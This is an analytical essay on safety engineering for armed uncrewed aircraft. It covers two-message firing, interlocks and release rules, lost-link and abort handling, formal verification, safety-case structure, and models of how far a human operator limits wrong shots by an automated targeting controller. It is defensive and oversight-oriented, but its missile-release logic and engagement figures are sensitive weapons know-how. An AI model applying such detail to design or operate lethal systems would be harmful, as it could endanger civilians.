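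The advice that "both messages should not originate within" the launching platform is ambiguous. It could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that one must come from elsewhere. The previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), has the same sentence but adds examples that favour the looser reading. In one, a satellite-navigation device on the launching aircraft blocks arming until the aircraft enters a selected area, and the fire command then comes from a different entity. The 2007 edition also states that an unmanned system may not fire on an arm command alone, or select a target and then treat an arm command as permission to fire.

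For human authorisation, what matters most is whether the operator or the controller sends the fire message. An operator who fires the missile has commanded the shot, even if the controller armed it. If the operator only arms the missile and lets the controller determine when to fire, the human has approved only the missile's readiness.

Two-message firing doesn't guarantee human involvement, because both editions allow the commanding entity to be a machine. The 2007 edition illustrates its two-message precept with a Navy weapon that has an "AUTO-SPECIAL" mode. Once the crew has switched this mode on, the system finds aircraft and missiles, evaluates the threat, assigns weapons and manages the engagement until it has destroyed the targets, without human input. Separating the messages protects well against slips, stray signals and single faults, but much less against a bad decision, since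 an operator who has mistaken a lorry for a launcher will willingly send both messages.

### Keeping the safeguards independent

DSP-10 recommends at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent release by itself. Important data should be stored in more than one area of memory, and the software should compare the copies before using them. The 2007 edition gives the example of an armed vehicle that fires only after three independent actions, so an inadvertent shot would require three errors.

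Counting the operator's actions can overstate the protection. Two buttons on the same screen require two actions, but one fault in the program that reads the screen could generate both messages. DSP-9, on partitioning software, gives a more useful pattern, in which a ground vehicle runs its stability checks and autonomous navigation on separate processors. The aircraft could similarly use one processor to propose attacks and another to control the missile's firing power. The second processor would also need the separate range data required in the hazard analysis.

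*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that, for some classes of engagement, each designated officer should have a separately administered interlock, and that force should require an "allow" verdict from all of them. The interlocks apply rules of engagement and commanders' instructions that people have encoded in advance. If one officer's rules are faulty, the other interlocks could therefore catch the error without any officer looking at the particular target. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

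### Energising the weapon late

OSP-4 recommends loading or energising weapons as late as possible, and DSP-4 recommends isolating the platform's power from firing circuits until somebody intends to fire. According to the guide, this could prevent a short circuit from setting off a missile, or a defensive weapon from responding to a false radar image. If the aircraft flies to the road with its firing circuit disconnected, neither a wiring fault nor an erroneous fire message can launch the missile on the way.

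Energising the missile late delays firing, and at the speed used earlier the launcher moves another 15 metres for every second the missile takes to become ready. The 2007 edition acknowledges that some users need weapons ready for combat as soon as possible, so "as late as possible" will come sooner on a ship expecting a missile attack than on an aircraft watching lorries.

### Which commands count as valid

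Under DSP-2, the system should accept commands only from its control entity and check that each is valid before carrying it out. It should refuse and report an invalid command, then take a predefined action, which may be to do nothing. Only one authorised entity should be able to command a platform at a time.

The 2007 edition gives examples from trials with two ground stations and two ground vehicles. In one, the operator of the first vehicle logged in to the second and controlled it, although its operator had not handed it over. In another, an operator was unknowingly watching video from the wrong vehicle while sending commands to the right one. Checking the sender's identity would not catch the second error. With armed aircraft, the same mistake could mean that an operator sees a launcher on one aircraft's video and sends the fire command to another aircraft that is following a bus. An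 approval should therefore name the aircraft, the weapon, the track and the image on which the operator based the decision.

A valid command here is one that the system can or may carry out in its current mode, even if the command is unwise. The 2007 edition gives the example of an operator who orders a vehicle off a cliff. The vehicle complies if its designers have defined the command as valid.

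DSP-6 adds some scrutiny of the target itself. In one example from the 2021 guide, a control entity mistakenly asks to fire on friendly forces, and a human commander recognises them and refuses. The guide recommends time-stamping the sensor data used for target selection and letting the operator change tactics or override commands before the system commits to fire. When no human can watch the engagement, other design features must prevent fire on an unintended target group. The precept does not specify how to tie an approval to a particular vehicle, so the hazard analysis requirement that approval lapses when tracking breaks is also needed.

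### Expiry and lost links

The expiry time for approvals comes from DSP-14. The guide also suggests considering a validity period for every safety-significant command, and limiting how many undelivered messages stay valid and for how long.

Undelivered messages are especially dangerous when a link fails and then returns. The 2007 edition describes an uncrewed aircraft that loses communications after it has energised its weapons and received a command to fire. It follows its lost-link instructions and turns for home, but the link returns on the way, and the aircraft might then execute the old command. Both editions recommend that the aircraft and its weapons default to an expected state, but the designer must decide what that state is. Above a civilian road, a sensible choice would be to disarm the missile, discard all pending messages and require a new approval.

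The 2021 guide requires less. It apparently allows the weapon to keep attacking targets that the operator selected before the link failed, at least until the approval expires. The guide is stricter if the target classifier develops a fault. The weapon should then alert the operator and stop attacking even preconfigured target groups. This difference is reasonable for identification, because a faulty classifier may be unable to find the chosen target, while a lost link does not affect the operator's earlier choice. But a lost link also prevents the operator from cancelling the attack.

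Cancelling every permission when the link drops would restore the human check, but an enemy could then disarm the aircraft by jamming the link. A short expiry time is a compromise. A 30-second permission lets the aircraft act alone for at most 30 seconds after the operator's last approval, compared with up to two hours under the permission to attack any launcher in the valley.

The system also needs time to recognise that it has lost the link. DSP-7, on states and modes, recommends a return to a safe state once an unexpected loss has lasted for a set period. If that period is five seconds, the aircraft may continue to behave normally for nearly five seconds while an abort command cannot reach it. Designers should allow for this when they set the expiry time.

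A preconfigured response may not be a good one. The guide describes an uncrewed boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat entered its preset safe state and spun until it ran out of fuel, and the guide suggests a remote shut-off switch as a possible alternative. An aircraft that returns home with a missile aboard may also endanger the people who meet it, so OSP-2 advises treating a system as unsafe until somebody or something has verified that it is safe.

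### Abort commands

DSP-8 calls for an abort function that stops the current operation, moves the system to a safe state and alerts the control entity. OSP-10 recommends keeping this function separate from the AI software and notes that it may need its own command pathway, so that one fault cannot disable both the controller and the means of stopping it. If one aircraft in a group does not respond to a command sent to the whole group, the operator should be able to abort that aircraft individually.

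An abort command can arrive within milliseconds of a fire command. The 2007 edition advises designers to consider this race condition, as well as commands that arrive out of sequence. For the example aircraft, the abort command should override the fire command if the missile has not yet left the aircraft.

The 2021 guide gives an example of a kill switch that requires two independent actions in a set order, to prevent accidental use. This makes sense if the switch destroys the aircraft or ends its mission. For a missile still on the rail, a single action is probably safer, because an accidental abort usually means losing one shot, while a late abort may lead to deaths.

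### Changes since 2007

The 2007 edition of the guide has 30 precepts and the 2021 edition has 36. Labels such as DSP-14 and DSP-15 refer to different subjects in the two editions.

| Subject | 2007 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Human consent to fire | No separate precept | OSP-8 |
| Targets that a human has predefined | No separate precept | DSP-14 |
| Two messages to fire | Separate precept, using "shall" | Advice under DSP-4 and DSP-10, using "should" |
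| Response to a lost link | Separate precept, using "shall" | Advice under DSP-11 and other precepts |
| Telling the operator which weapon is about to fire | Separate precept, using "shall" | Weapon status and unique identifiers, under other precepts |

The newer edition defines the human's role much more clearly, but the 2007 edition is firmer about the mechanism. Both are guidance, though the 2007 edition explains that it uses "shall" or "should" depending on how concerned the safety community was. Its contributors also compared the precepts with more than 115 policy and guidance documents and found that neither departmental nor service policy addressed two-message firing.

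The 2021 edition uses "should" for all its precepts, so the change of verb probably doesn't indicate less concern about this one. Moving the two-message provision from a precept to supporting advice may matter more, because programmes should document departures from precepts, but a programme could plausibly claim to follow DSP-4 by some means other than two messages.

### The release rule

None of the 36 precepts in the 2021 edition makes the weapon's range a condition of firing. The guide expects programmes to add precepts for their own hazards, and this one comes directly from the hazard analysis. Together with the advice on permission, targets and aborts, it gives a rule that fits on one line:

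release ⇒ P ∧ (t < t_exp) ∧ (current = approved) ∧ E ∧ ¬A

P means a valid permission exists, t is the time, and t_exp is when the permission expires. "Current" is the target the weapon is now tracking, and "approved" is the one the operator chose. E means the target is inside the engagement envelope, and A means an abort is active. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The arrow means release may happen only if everything to its right is true, and even then the rule does not require the weapon to fire.

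The launcher from the range calculation can serve as a test. It is driving away at 15 metres per second, and the missile can reach it only if it is within 7,600 metres at release. The operator approves an attack when it is 7,500 metres away, and the permission lasts 30 seconds. As before, the figures ignore the aircraft's movement.

| Time after approval | Distance | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
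| 0 seconds | 7,500 m | The operator approves the launcher | All conditions hold |
| 5 seconds | 7,575 m | The operator sends the arm message | The missile arms |
| 10 seconds | 7,650 m | The operator sends the fire message | The interlock refuses because the launcher is out of reach |
| 12 seconds | 7,680 m | The launcher stops, which extends the missile's reach to 8,000 m | All conditions hold again, but the missile stays on the rail |
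| 20 seconds | 7,680 m | The operator checks the video and sends a new fire message | The missile leaves |

The interlock must discard a refused fire command instead of holding it until conditions improve, which the one-line rule does not require. The rule would permit a shot at 12 seconds. If the system had stored the refused command, the missile would launch then, two seconds after the operator had seen the command fail, even though the launcher may have stopped beside a school bus.

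The calculation also has to allow for delay. If the missile leaves one second after the final check, the launcher travels another 15 metres, so the interlock has to block shots beyond 7,585 metres while the launcher is moving away at this speed. Even the shot at 20 seconds will fall short if the launcher drives off at 15 metres per second as the missile leaves. Designers could prevent that miss by setting the interlock as if every target will flee at 20 metres per second, which lowers the limit to about 7,467 metres. However, this setting would also have blocked the original shot at 7,500 metres. Designers have to decide how many shots that would have hit they are willing to lose to prevent such misses.

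### Deterministic checkpoints

When software applies the release rule, the rule is an example of what the Department of Defense guide calls a deterministic checkpoint. AI software may respond unpredictably, and engineers may have no complete specification to test it against. The code at the checkpoint is much simpler and always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify it separately. The guide cites an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, which surrounds a complex function with a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions.

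A checkpoint of this kind gives the autonomous function a task, then compares the resulting plan with set bounds on duration, area and movement. If the plan passes, the checkpoint authorises it. In semi-autonomous operation, the checkpoint instead sends the plan and the comparison results to the operator, who decides whether to proceed. The guide also suggests limits on the confidence of a learned model. When a prediction's confidence falls outside them, the system rejects the option and returns the decision to a human.

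The aircraft would need to run this check before the request reaches the operator, so that the operator isn't asked about launchers that are out of range, and again immediately before release, in case anything has changed since approval. The final check should cover the operator's commands as well as the controller's. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a "shield" for an uncrewed aircraft that treats the human operator and the automated planner as a single source of commands. Operators may overlook a safety requirement because they are tired, overloaded or unsure how the planner will carry out an order. The shield corrects a waypoint command when a violation of the safety properties would otherwise become unavoidable.

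The guide particularly recommends software checkpoints where no human can be in or on the loop, so a checkpoint can replace human authorisation as well as support it. Checkpoints are better substitutes for human checks on range, time and area than for checks on identity, because simple code cannot determine whether the classifier has identified a lorry correctly.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, also supports a separate layer that authorises the actions of robots, vehicles and drones. It recommends measuring how well the layer intervenes as well as how well the system performs its tasks. For a weapon, engineers would have to count the bad shots that the layer stopped and the good ones that it blocked. The review bases its case on inference from earlier work and lists findings that would weaken that case, such as benchmarks in which using a model's own confidence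 consistently prevented failures across different machines.

### Proving that the software obeys the rule

Testing can reveal violations of the release rule but cannot show that the software will never break it. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that exhaustive formal verification can prove that a system has no behaviour that violates a requirement. Engineers describe the system and the requirement in a mathematical language, and a computer checks every possible execution or helps construct a proof.

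One such language is Event-B, which represents a system as variables and events that change them. Each event has a guard, a condition that must be true before the event can occur. For the missile, "release" would be an event and the right-hand side of the release rule would be its guard. The engineer also states invariants, which must always hold. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) sets out the proof that each event requires. Omitting some detail, it has this form:

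I(v) ∧ G(v) ∧ (v′ = F(v)) ⇒ I(v′)

If the invariant I and the guard G hold for the current variables v, and the event F changes v to v′, then I must also hold for v′. If every event meets this condition and I holds in the starting state, no sequence of events can break the invariant.

Writing the invariant can expose a mistake in the requirement. An engineer might begin with "whenever a missile is in flight, its target is inside the envelope". The proof would fail on the event where the launcher drives on after release, because nothing on the aircraft can prevent that. The engineer would instead have to record the conditions at release and require that they satisfied the rule.

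Event-B models start simple and gain detail through refinement. The first version might require only a permission, and later versions could add the expiry time, target match and envelope. In each refined event, the new guard must imply the old one, so added detail cannot allow a shot that the simpler model prohibited.

Colley and Butler (2012), in *A Formal, Systematic Approach to STPA using Event-B Refinement and Proof*, proposed combining this method with STPA, the hazard analysis used earlier. Dghaym, Hoang and colleagues, in *An STPA-based Formal Composition Framework for Trustworthy Autonomous Maritime Systems*, applied a similar combination to a team of uncrewed surface, underwater and aerial vehicles. The vehicles could not avoid collisions themselves and depended on plans from a management system. The analysis produced a requirement that a vehicle that had lost communications follow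 a predetermined plan after a preset timeout. The vehicles were unarmed, but an expiring permission to fire needs similar logic.

Model checking is an alternative that automatically searches every state of a model. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) describes how Webster and colleagues used it to check an uncrewed aircraft's control system against the Rules of the Air. One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission, which has the same form as the release rule. Formalising all of the rules, which run to about 15,000 words, would have been impractical, partly because some passages can be read in more than one way. A phrase such as "human consent" in OSP-8 would raise the same difficulty. Before anyone can check it, somebody has to decide who may consent, to what and for how long.

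*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that large models can also overwhelm the checker. A model of the missile that distinguishes 10,000 distances, 30 seconds, 100 possible tracks for the current target and 100 for the approved target already has three billion combinations. An engineer can reduce the release rule to five yes-or-no conditions, with only 32 combinations, exactly one of which permits release. The checker can examine these almost instantly, but the model no longer includes the calculation that decides whether the launcher is inside the envelope. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016) compares formal verification with simulation partly because the models used for checking are so abstract.

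The target match has a similar limitation. In the model, "current = approved" compares two track numbers. If the tracker has assigned the launcher's number to a bus, the numbers are equal, the guard is true and the missile flies at the bus, even though the software satisfies the rule and the proof is correct. To show that track 7 is still the launcher, engineers need evidence from tests of the camera, the classifier and the tracker, and from experiments on the operator who views their output.

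## The safety argument and its arithmetic

A proof that the software obeys the release rule is only one piece of evidence in a safety case. Engineers must also argue that requiring the operator's command removes real danger, and that waiting for it doesn't put too many other people at risk.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), working at the London consultancy Adelard for the UK defence laboratory Dstl, produced templates for arguments about autonomous systems with machine-learning components. Each argument consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. Engineers break the top claim into smaller claims until facts can directly support or refute each one. They justify each breakdown with a "side claim", such as an explanation of why the smaller claims cover everything in the larger one.

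The templates exclude autonomous war-fighting, so they give no authority to a safety case for a weapon, but their structure still suits such a case. For the armed aircraft, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to patrol this road in daylight with one trained operator. Here is an illustrative breakdown.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missile leaves without the operator's command | Proof of the release rule, tests of the firing circuit | The installed software matches the model in the proof | One fault can produce both the arm and the fire message |
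| The operator rejects nearly all wrong targets that the controller proposes | Classifier trials, experiments with operators | The operator can see what the controller got wrong | Operators approve most track swaps |
| The interlock blocks shots that cannot reach the target | Firing trials, comparison with a second range measurement | The interlock holds the figures for the missile actually loaded | Controller and interlock share a wrong weapon profile |
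| Holding fire seldom leaves people exposed to rockets | Link records, response times, coverage of other defences | Somebody else can attack the launcher | Jamming often outlasts the time available |

The side claim is that these four subclaims cover every serious hazard. It depends on the hazard analysis, and it is always open to challenge because nobody can list every cause of an unsafe command.

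Bloomfield and colleagues ask engineers to search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which operators approved half of the wrong targets. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. If the trial used sharper video than the radio link delivers, operators may still do well over the real road, but the trial is no longer good evidence that they will. Engineers can also look for defeaters by writing a counter-case, which is an argument against the claim. For the aircraft, a counter-case could start from the fact that the video, the label and the map position all reach the operator through the controller.

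The subclaim about the operator is probably the easiest to neglect. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) accept that a person standing by to intervene can serve as a safety function, but the safety case must then argue that this person will intervene reliably. They say that people often ignore or play down this step, and they warn against answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that". They also advise analysts to start with the system stripped of pure safety features, including any operator who is there only for safety. For the aircraft, this means first estimating how often the controller alone would choose a wrong target, then how many of those errors an operator would catch.

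### Equivalence, compliance and hazard reduction

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard Def Stan 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, requires a safety case before anyone can certify an autonomous system. In 2008 there was no guidance on how to structure one. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly reviewed several approaches in *Structuring Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2008). Engineers could argue that the system is equivalent to a human, derive the capabilities it needs from its level of autonomy, or work out an explicit rationale for the precepts in the US unmanned-systems guide. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly judged much of the published advice to be "either of very low value or potentially dangerous".

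An equivalence argument for the aircraft would be that it attacks wrong targets no more often than a crewed aircraft on the same patrol. This has some appeal because people already accept the crewed aircraft. The 2009 paper by Alexander and colleagues recommends treating an autonomous machine and its responsible operator as one unit, which looks the same from outside as a crewed equivalent and can have the same top-level requirements.

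The comparison needs a lot of evidence, however. Suppose crews attack the wrong vehicle once in every 200 attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the new aircraft does at least as well, engineers would need about 600 realistic trials without a wrong attack, since 0.995⁵⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. Taking the crew off the aircraft also lowers the total risk to life, and designers can use that reduction as a "spare budget" to justify, say, cheaper components. Alexander and colleagues observe that people tend to use the same reduction several times.

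Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) point out in York University's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, so equivalence may be a poor test. Average error rates also conceal how errors cluster. Two aircraft can have the same error rate over a year even though one made all its errors in a single afternoon.

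A compliance argument claims that the aircraft follows an accepted set of rules, such as the 36 precepts in the 2021 guide from the US Department of Defense. An assessor can check this fairly easily, but the argument depends on the rules being adequate. An aircraft could follow all 36 precepts and still have no range interlock. A review by the NDIA, a US defence industry association, found that the 2007 edition allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not even ensure a human in the loop "at any level". *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) describes engineers making a similar argument about self-driving vehicles, by showing that the vehicles met safety standards not written for autonomy.

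The alternative is to argue hazard by hazard. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter, 2019) sets out five principles for doing this with learned software. The examples here apply them to the aircraft's classifier.

1. Define safety requirements for the software's part in each hazard. The classifier may mislabel no more than a stated share of long lorries.
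2. Carry the intent of those requirements into the design. The training images include plenty of timber lorries.
3. Satisfy the requirements. Tests on new images confirm the error rate.
4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour. The classifier is confidently wrong in snow, so the controller stops proposing attacks when it snows.
5. Match the confidence in all this to the software's contribution to the risk. A classifier that can start an attack needs stronger evidence than one that only sorts recorded video.

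McCloskey and colleagues acknowledge that even a vast number of tests may not be enough, and that engineers have no agreed levels of rigour for machine learning as they do for ordinary software. They suggest using STPA for the human's part, and the safety case must also address any mismatch between how the operator thinks the system works and how it is actually designed.

The hazard-by-hazard argument is the best structure for a weapon's safety case, because it is the only approach here that requires engineers to say which harm the human command reduces. The precepts are still a useful checklist for finding omissions, and the record of crewed aircraft helps officials decide what error rate to tolerate. Engineers also don't have to start from nothing. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that engineers can keep their existing safety processes but should supplement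 them for autonomous systems.

### Inside and outside the operating context

SACE, which reached version 1.1 in July 2026, builds on a hazard argument. The top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into a claim about operation within a defined context and one that the system stays safe when it leaves that context. For operation inside the context, engineers must show that they have found the hazardous scenarios and that a "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour, deals with them. They must also justify their confidence at key points, for example by arguing that their list of scenarios is complete enough.

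Suppose the aircraft's operating context is daylight, clear air and a video delay of less than half a second, and fog drifts across the road. The safety case needs evidence that the controller will detect the boundary of this context, cross it safely and then follow a strategy that keeps the risk low. If the controller fails to detect the fog, a human-on-the-loop aircraft may fire in conditions that nobody has assessed. A human-in-the-loop aircraft still needs a command from an operator, who can see the fog. This is an advantage of authorisation, but a limited one, because fog spoils the operator's video as well as the classifier's.

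SACE doesn't settle whether the aircraft is acceptable. It covers only work before deployment, considers one system at a time, leaves legal and ethical questions to other guidance, and takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. For a weapon, that definition must specify how many missed launchers count as equal to one attack on a lorry.

### Certifying the weapon's judgement

In the Royal Navy's safety cases, a certificate states that a weapon is "safe to operate", and a separate declaration states that trained people will "operate safely". For a handgun, the certificate covers design and maintenance, and the soldier's training covers when to pull the trigger. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) argues that these two statements overlap once software decides when to fire, and proposes a method for certifying that such a weapon is "safe to operate itself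 safely".

An earlier conference paper by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, explains why the existing arrangements struggle. It says the Navy's training authorities know how to train people but not how to validate training data, and its equipment authorities cannot assess a learned system's decisions with the usual software integrity levels. The new certificate would therefore supplement ordinary hardware and software certification. Spayne and colleagues interviewed 20 people from the Ministry of Defence and industry, and most of them confused automated systems with autonomous ones. The researchers expect that some systems will never earn the certificate, and they ask whether a given capability needs autonomy at all. They were still validating their model through interviews when they wrote the paper, so the paper is better evidence of a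 gap in certification than of a way to close it.

Human authorisation keeps part of the handgun arrangement. The Navy can train and examine the person who decides to fire, and a named officer, the duty holder, can accept the remaining risk. However, unlike a handgun, the aircraft's controller identifies the target, and that judgement needs its own evidence even when a human makes the final decision. Under a veto, the software also decides to fire unless the operator objects, so engineers have to support a much more ambitious claim.

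### How many wrong shots one fault can cause

Paul Scharre's argument for a human in the loop, in the 2016 CNAS report on operational risk, concerns "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a human corrects it. This depends on the weapon's power, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, and on how long the correction takes. The argument doesn't require operators to make fewer mistakes than machines.

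Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical. Suppose the same fault makes all four mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Human decision | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | Launch at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong object close to the intended target |
| Harpy, a munition that can circle for over two and a half hours | Launch into an area that may contain radars | Hit one wrong object anywhere in a wide area |
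| Drone that asks before each shot (hypothetical) | Approve each radar | Hit one wrong object, after which the operator can refuse further shots |
| Drone that fires by itself (hypothetical) | Send it on patrol | Hit one wrong object after another until its missiles run out |

Suppose the aircraft above the road carries four missiles, and a fault makes the controller propose only wrong targets. Without a human check, it fires all four. If an operator has a chance d of spotting each error and grounds the aircraft after spotting one, the average number of wrong releases is (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + (1 − d)³ + (1 − d)⁴. That is about 0.25 when d is 80%, and about 1.8 when d is 30%, which is still less than half the number without a check.

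A veto also limits the damage, but how much depends on how fast the controller fires and how fast the operator reacts. If the controller fires every ten seconds and the operator needs 25 seconds after the first launch to understand the problem and stop the firing, the controller will already have launched three missiles.

The argument is stronger for a fleet. Identical aircraft run identical software, so a fault in one is probably present in all, and 50 aircraft could release 200 missiles at the wrong targets. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make the same mistake in the same way. This is broadly right, although operators who share training, displays and procedures will vary less than people in general.

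Better testing makes such faults rarer but does not remove them. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing has sometimes reduced software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

Scharre also describes a case in which people prevented the first wrong hit. In April 1999 the crew of a US F-15E were steering a missile towards a suspected radar site in Serbia. Shortly before impact they recognised the outline of a church and diverted the missile into an empty field. They could do this because they had a live view from the camera in the missile's nose and could steer it until impact. An operator who sees one image and presses "approve" has much less information and control.

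### The UNIDIR objection

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, also published in 2016, is more pessimistic. It warns that human-machine teams would not be enough by themselves to prevent unintended harm.

One reason is that a backup can cause accidents. A human check adds displays, messages and handovers to the system, and these can interact in ways nobody foresaw. People may also take more risks because they believe the backup will protect them. For example, the controller's designers could accept a weaker classifier because an operator will check its proposals, and the operator could approve those proposals quickly because they assume the classifier is right.

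UNIDIR also argues that people and machines are not interchangeable. Automation changes what the human has to do, and often makes it harder. Surprises are most likely when the machine acts without immediate instructions, when its users do not fully understand how it behaves, and when it gives them little feedback about what it is doing or will do next. A track that jumps from a launcher to a bus without alerting the operator fits this description.

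Safety also competes with other aims. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who keeps radio silence to preserve surprise, even though this prevents an operator from monitoring the weapon. If every shot needed authorisation, radio silence would leave an autonomous aircraft unable to fire. The commander would then have a strong incentive to approve strikes across a whole valley in advance.

Much of this leaves Scharre's argument intact, because he accepts that a human in the loop may not notice a failure until after it has happened. The disagreement is about whether the operator will learn enough from the first wrong shot to prevent the next. After a missile destroys a timber lorry, the operator sees smoke, wreckage and perhaps a label reading "launcher destroyed". If that label comes from the same faulty classifier, the operator may approve the next lorry too. Limiting the damage therefore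 depends on feedback that the fault hasn't affected, such as a second camera or a report from the ground.

### A model with 1,000 proposed shots

A small model makes these arguments easier to compare. All its inputs are invented, and measured rates of detection and compliance have to come from experiments. The letters stand for the following quantities:

- N = 1,000 shots that the controller proposes
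- w = 2%, the share aimed at wrong targets, so 20 are wrong and 980 are proper
- d = 80%, the share of wrong targets that the operator spots
- f = 5%, the share of proper targets that the operator rejects by mistake
- v = 50%, the chance that a veto arrives in time
- ℓ, the share of the time that the radio link is down, which starts at zero

With authorisation, a wrong release happens only if the link is up and the operator misses the error. With a veto, it happens unless the link is up, the operator spots the error and the veto arrives in time.

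| | Wrong releases | Proper shots withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | N × w × (1 − ℓ) × (1 − d) | N × (1 − w) × [ℓ + (1 − ℓ) × f] |
| Veto | N × w × [1 − (1 − ℓ) × d × v] | N × (1 − w) × (1 − ℓ) × f × v |

Without a human check, the aircraft would fire 20 missiles at wrong targets and withhold no proper shots. The formulas give these averages for three cases.

| Case | Wrong releases, authorisation | Wrong releases, veto | Proper shots withheld, authorisation | Proper shots withheld, veto |
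|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link always up, operator spots 80% | 4 | 12 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Link always up, operator spots 30% | 14 | 17 | 49 | 24.5 |
| Link down 30% of the time, operator spots 80% | 2.8 | 14.4 | 328 | 17 |

In the first case, authorisation prevents 16 of the 20 wrong releases and the veto prevents eight. The entire difference comes from late vetoes. If every veto arrived in time and the link never failed, the two arrangements would give the same results. A veto is therefore a much better safeguard on an aircraft that waits two minutes before firing than on one that waits two seconds.

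Both arrangements block about three proper shots for each wrong release they prevent (49 ÷ 16, or 24.5 ÷ 8). The general formula for this ratio is (1 − w) × f ÷ (w × d), and it rises as wrong proposals become rarer. If only 0.2% of proposals were wrong, the operator would block about 31 proper shots for each wrong one. An operator who is well worth having with a poor classifier may therefore block many more proper shots for each wrong one with an excellent classifier, unless the better classifier also makes the operator less likely to reject proper targets.

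In the second case, the operator relies on the same faulty information as the machine. Detection could fall to 30% if five in eight errors were invisible on the operator's screen and the operator spotted 80% of the rest. An independent view of the road would help the operator catch the invisible errors, but taking more care over the screen would not.

In the third case, authorisation leaves only 2.8 wrong releases. This is fewer than with a perfect link because the aircraft can't fire 30% of the time, not because the operator is better at spotting errors. The aircraft therefore withholds 328 of the 980 proper shots, while the veto aircraft withholds about 17 because it keeps firing without supervision. Compared with the veto, authorisation withholds about 27 more proper shots for each additional wrong release it prevents.

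That loss may well be acceptable over a civilian road but is probably far too great for a ship under missile attack. The model assigns every proper shot the same value, so it can't show when the loss is acceptable.

Several other assumptions matter:

- The operator is equally good at spotting errors under both arrangements, although people may pay less attention when the machine will act without them.
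- Link failures are unrelated to what the aircraft is looking at. In practice, an enemy may jam the link just when launchers appear.
- No approval outlasts the link, so an aircraft with a two-hour permission for the whole valley would behave much more like the veto aircraft when the link is down.
- The model covers only wrong targets, and an interlock deals with range separately.

The averages also treat errors as independent. Suppose instead that one fault causes all 20 wrong proposals, and that the operator has an 80% chance of recognising the fault and rejecting them all, but otherwise approves them all. Authorisation still leaves four wrong releases on average, but the actual number is either zero, with 80% probability, or 20. This matters for both Scharre's argument and UNIDIR's objection, because a human between shots limits the damage from one fault only if each new request gives that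 person a fresh chance to notice it.

### How much the operator contributes

The wrong-release model measures outcomes, but not how much of the outcome comes from the human, which Douer and Meyer (2018) measure in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call this "causal responsibility", which is separate from legal or moral blame. An operator may have full legal responsibility for a strike but almost no influence on it.

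The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is. For an outcome with probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p × log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a weapon, Douer and Meyer define the human share as:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon engages an object, and Y is the machine's classification of that object. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. If the operator always follows the machine, Y determines Z and the human share is 0. If Z is independent of Y, the share is 1.

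Douer and Meyer applied this to a simplified weapon that finds objects, classifies them as targets or non-targets and involves a human before it engages. In their main example, 20% of the objects are targets. The human and the machine each observe a different property of the object, and each has a "sensitivity", the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The simulated operator knows how good the machine is and combines both sources of information in the best possible way.

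The human share depends heavily on the ratio of the two sensitivities. It falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. When the two are equal, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are good, and between 60% and 80% if both are poor. The share also rises when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. An operator who dreads hitting civilians much more than the designers did will rely less on the machine, even if the machine is more sensitive.

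Equal scores in this model are a poor reason to treat a veto as equivalent to authorisation. In-the-loop and on-the-loop control can score the same because the operator decides in both cases, but only because the model leaves out time. In the 1,000-shot example, late vetoes and lost links account for the whole gap between the two.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because a person may have the final word and still hardly affect what happens. This is convincing as a warning about labels but less so as an argument about safety, because a small human contribution can be very valuable.

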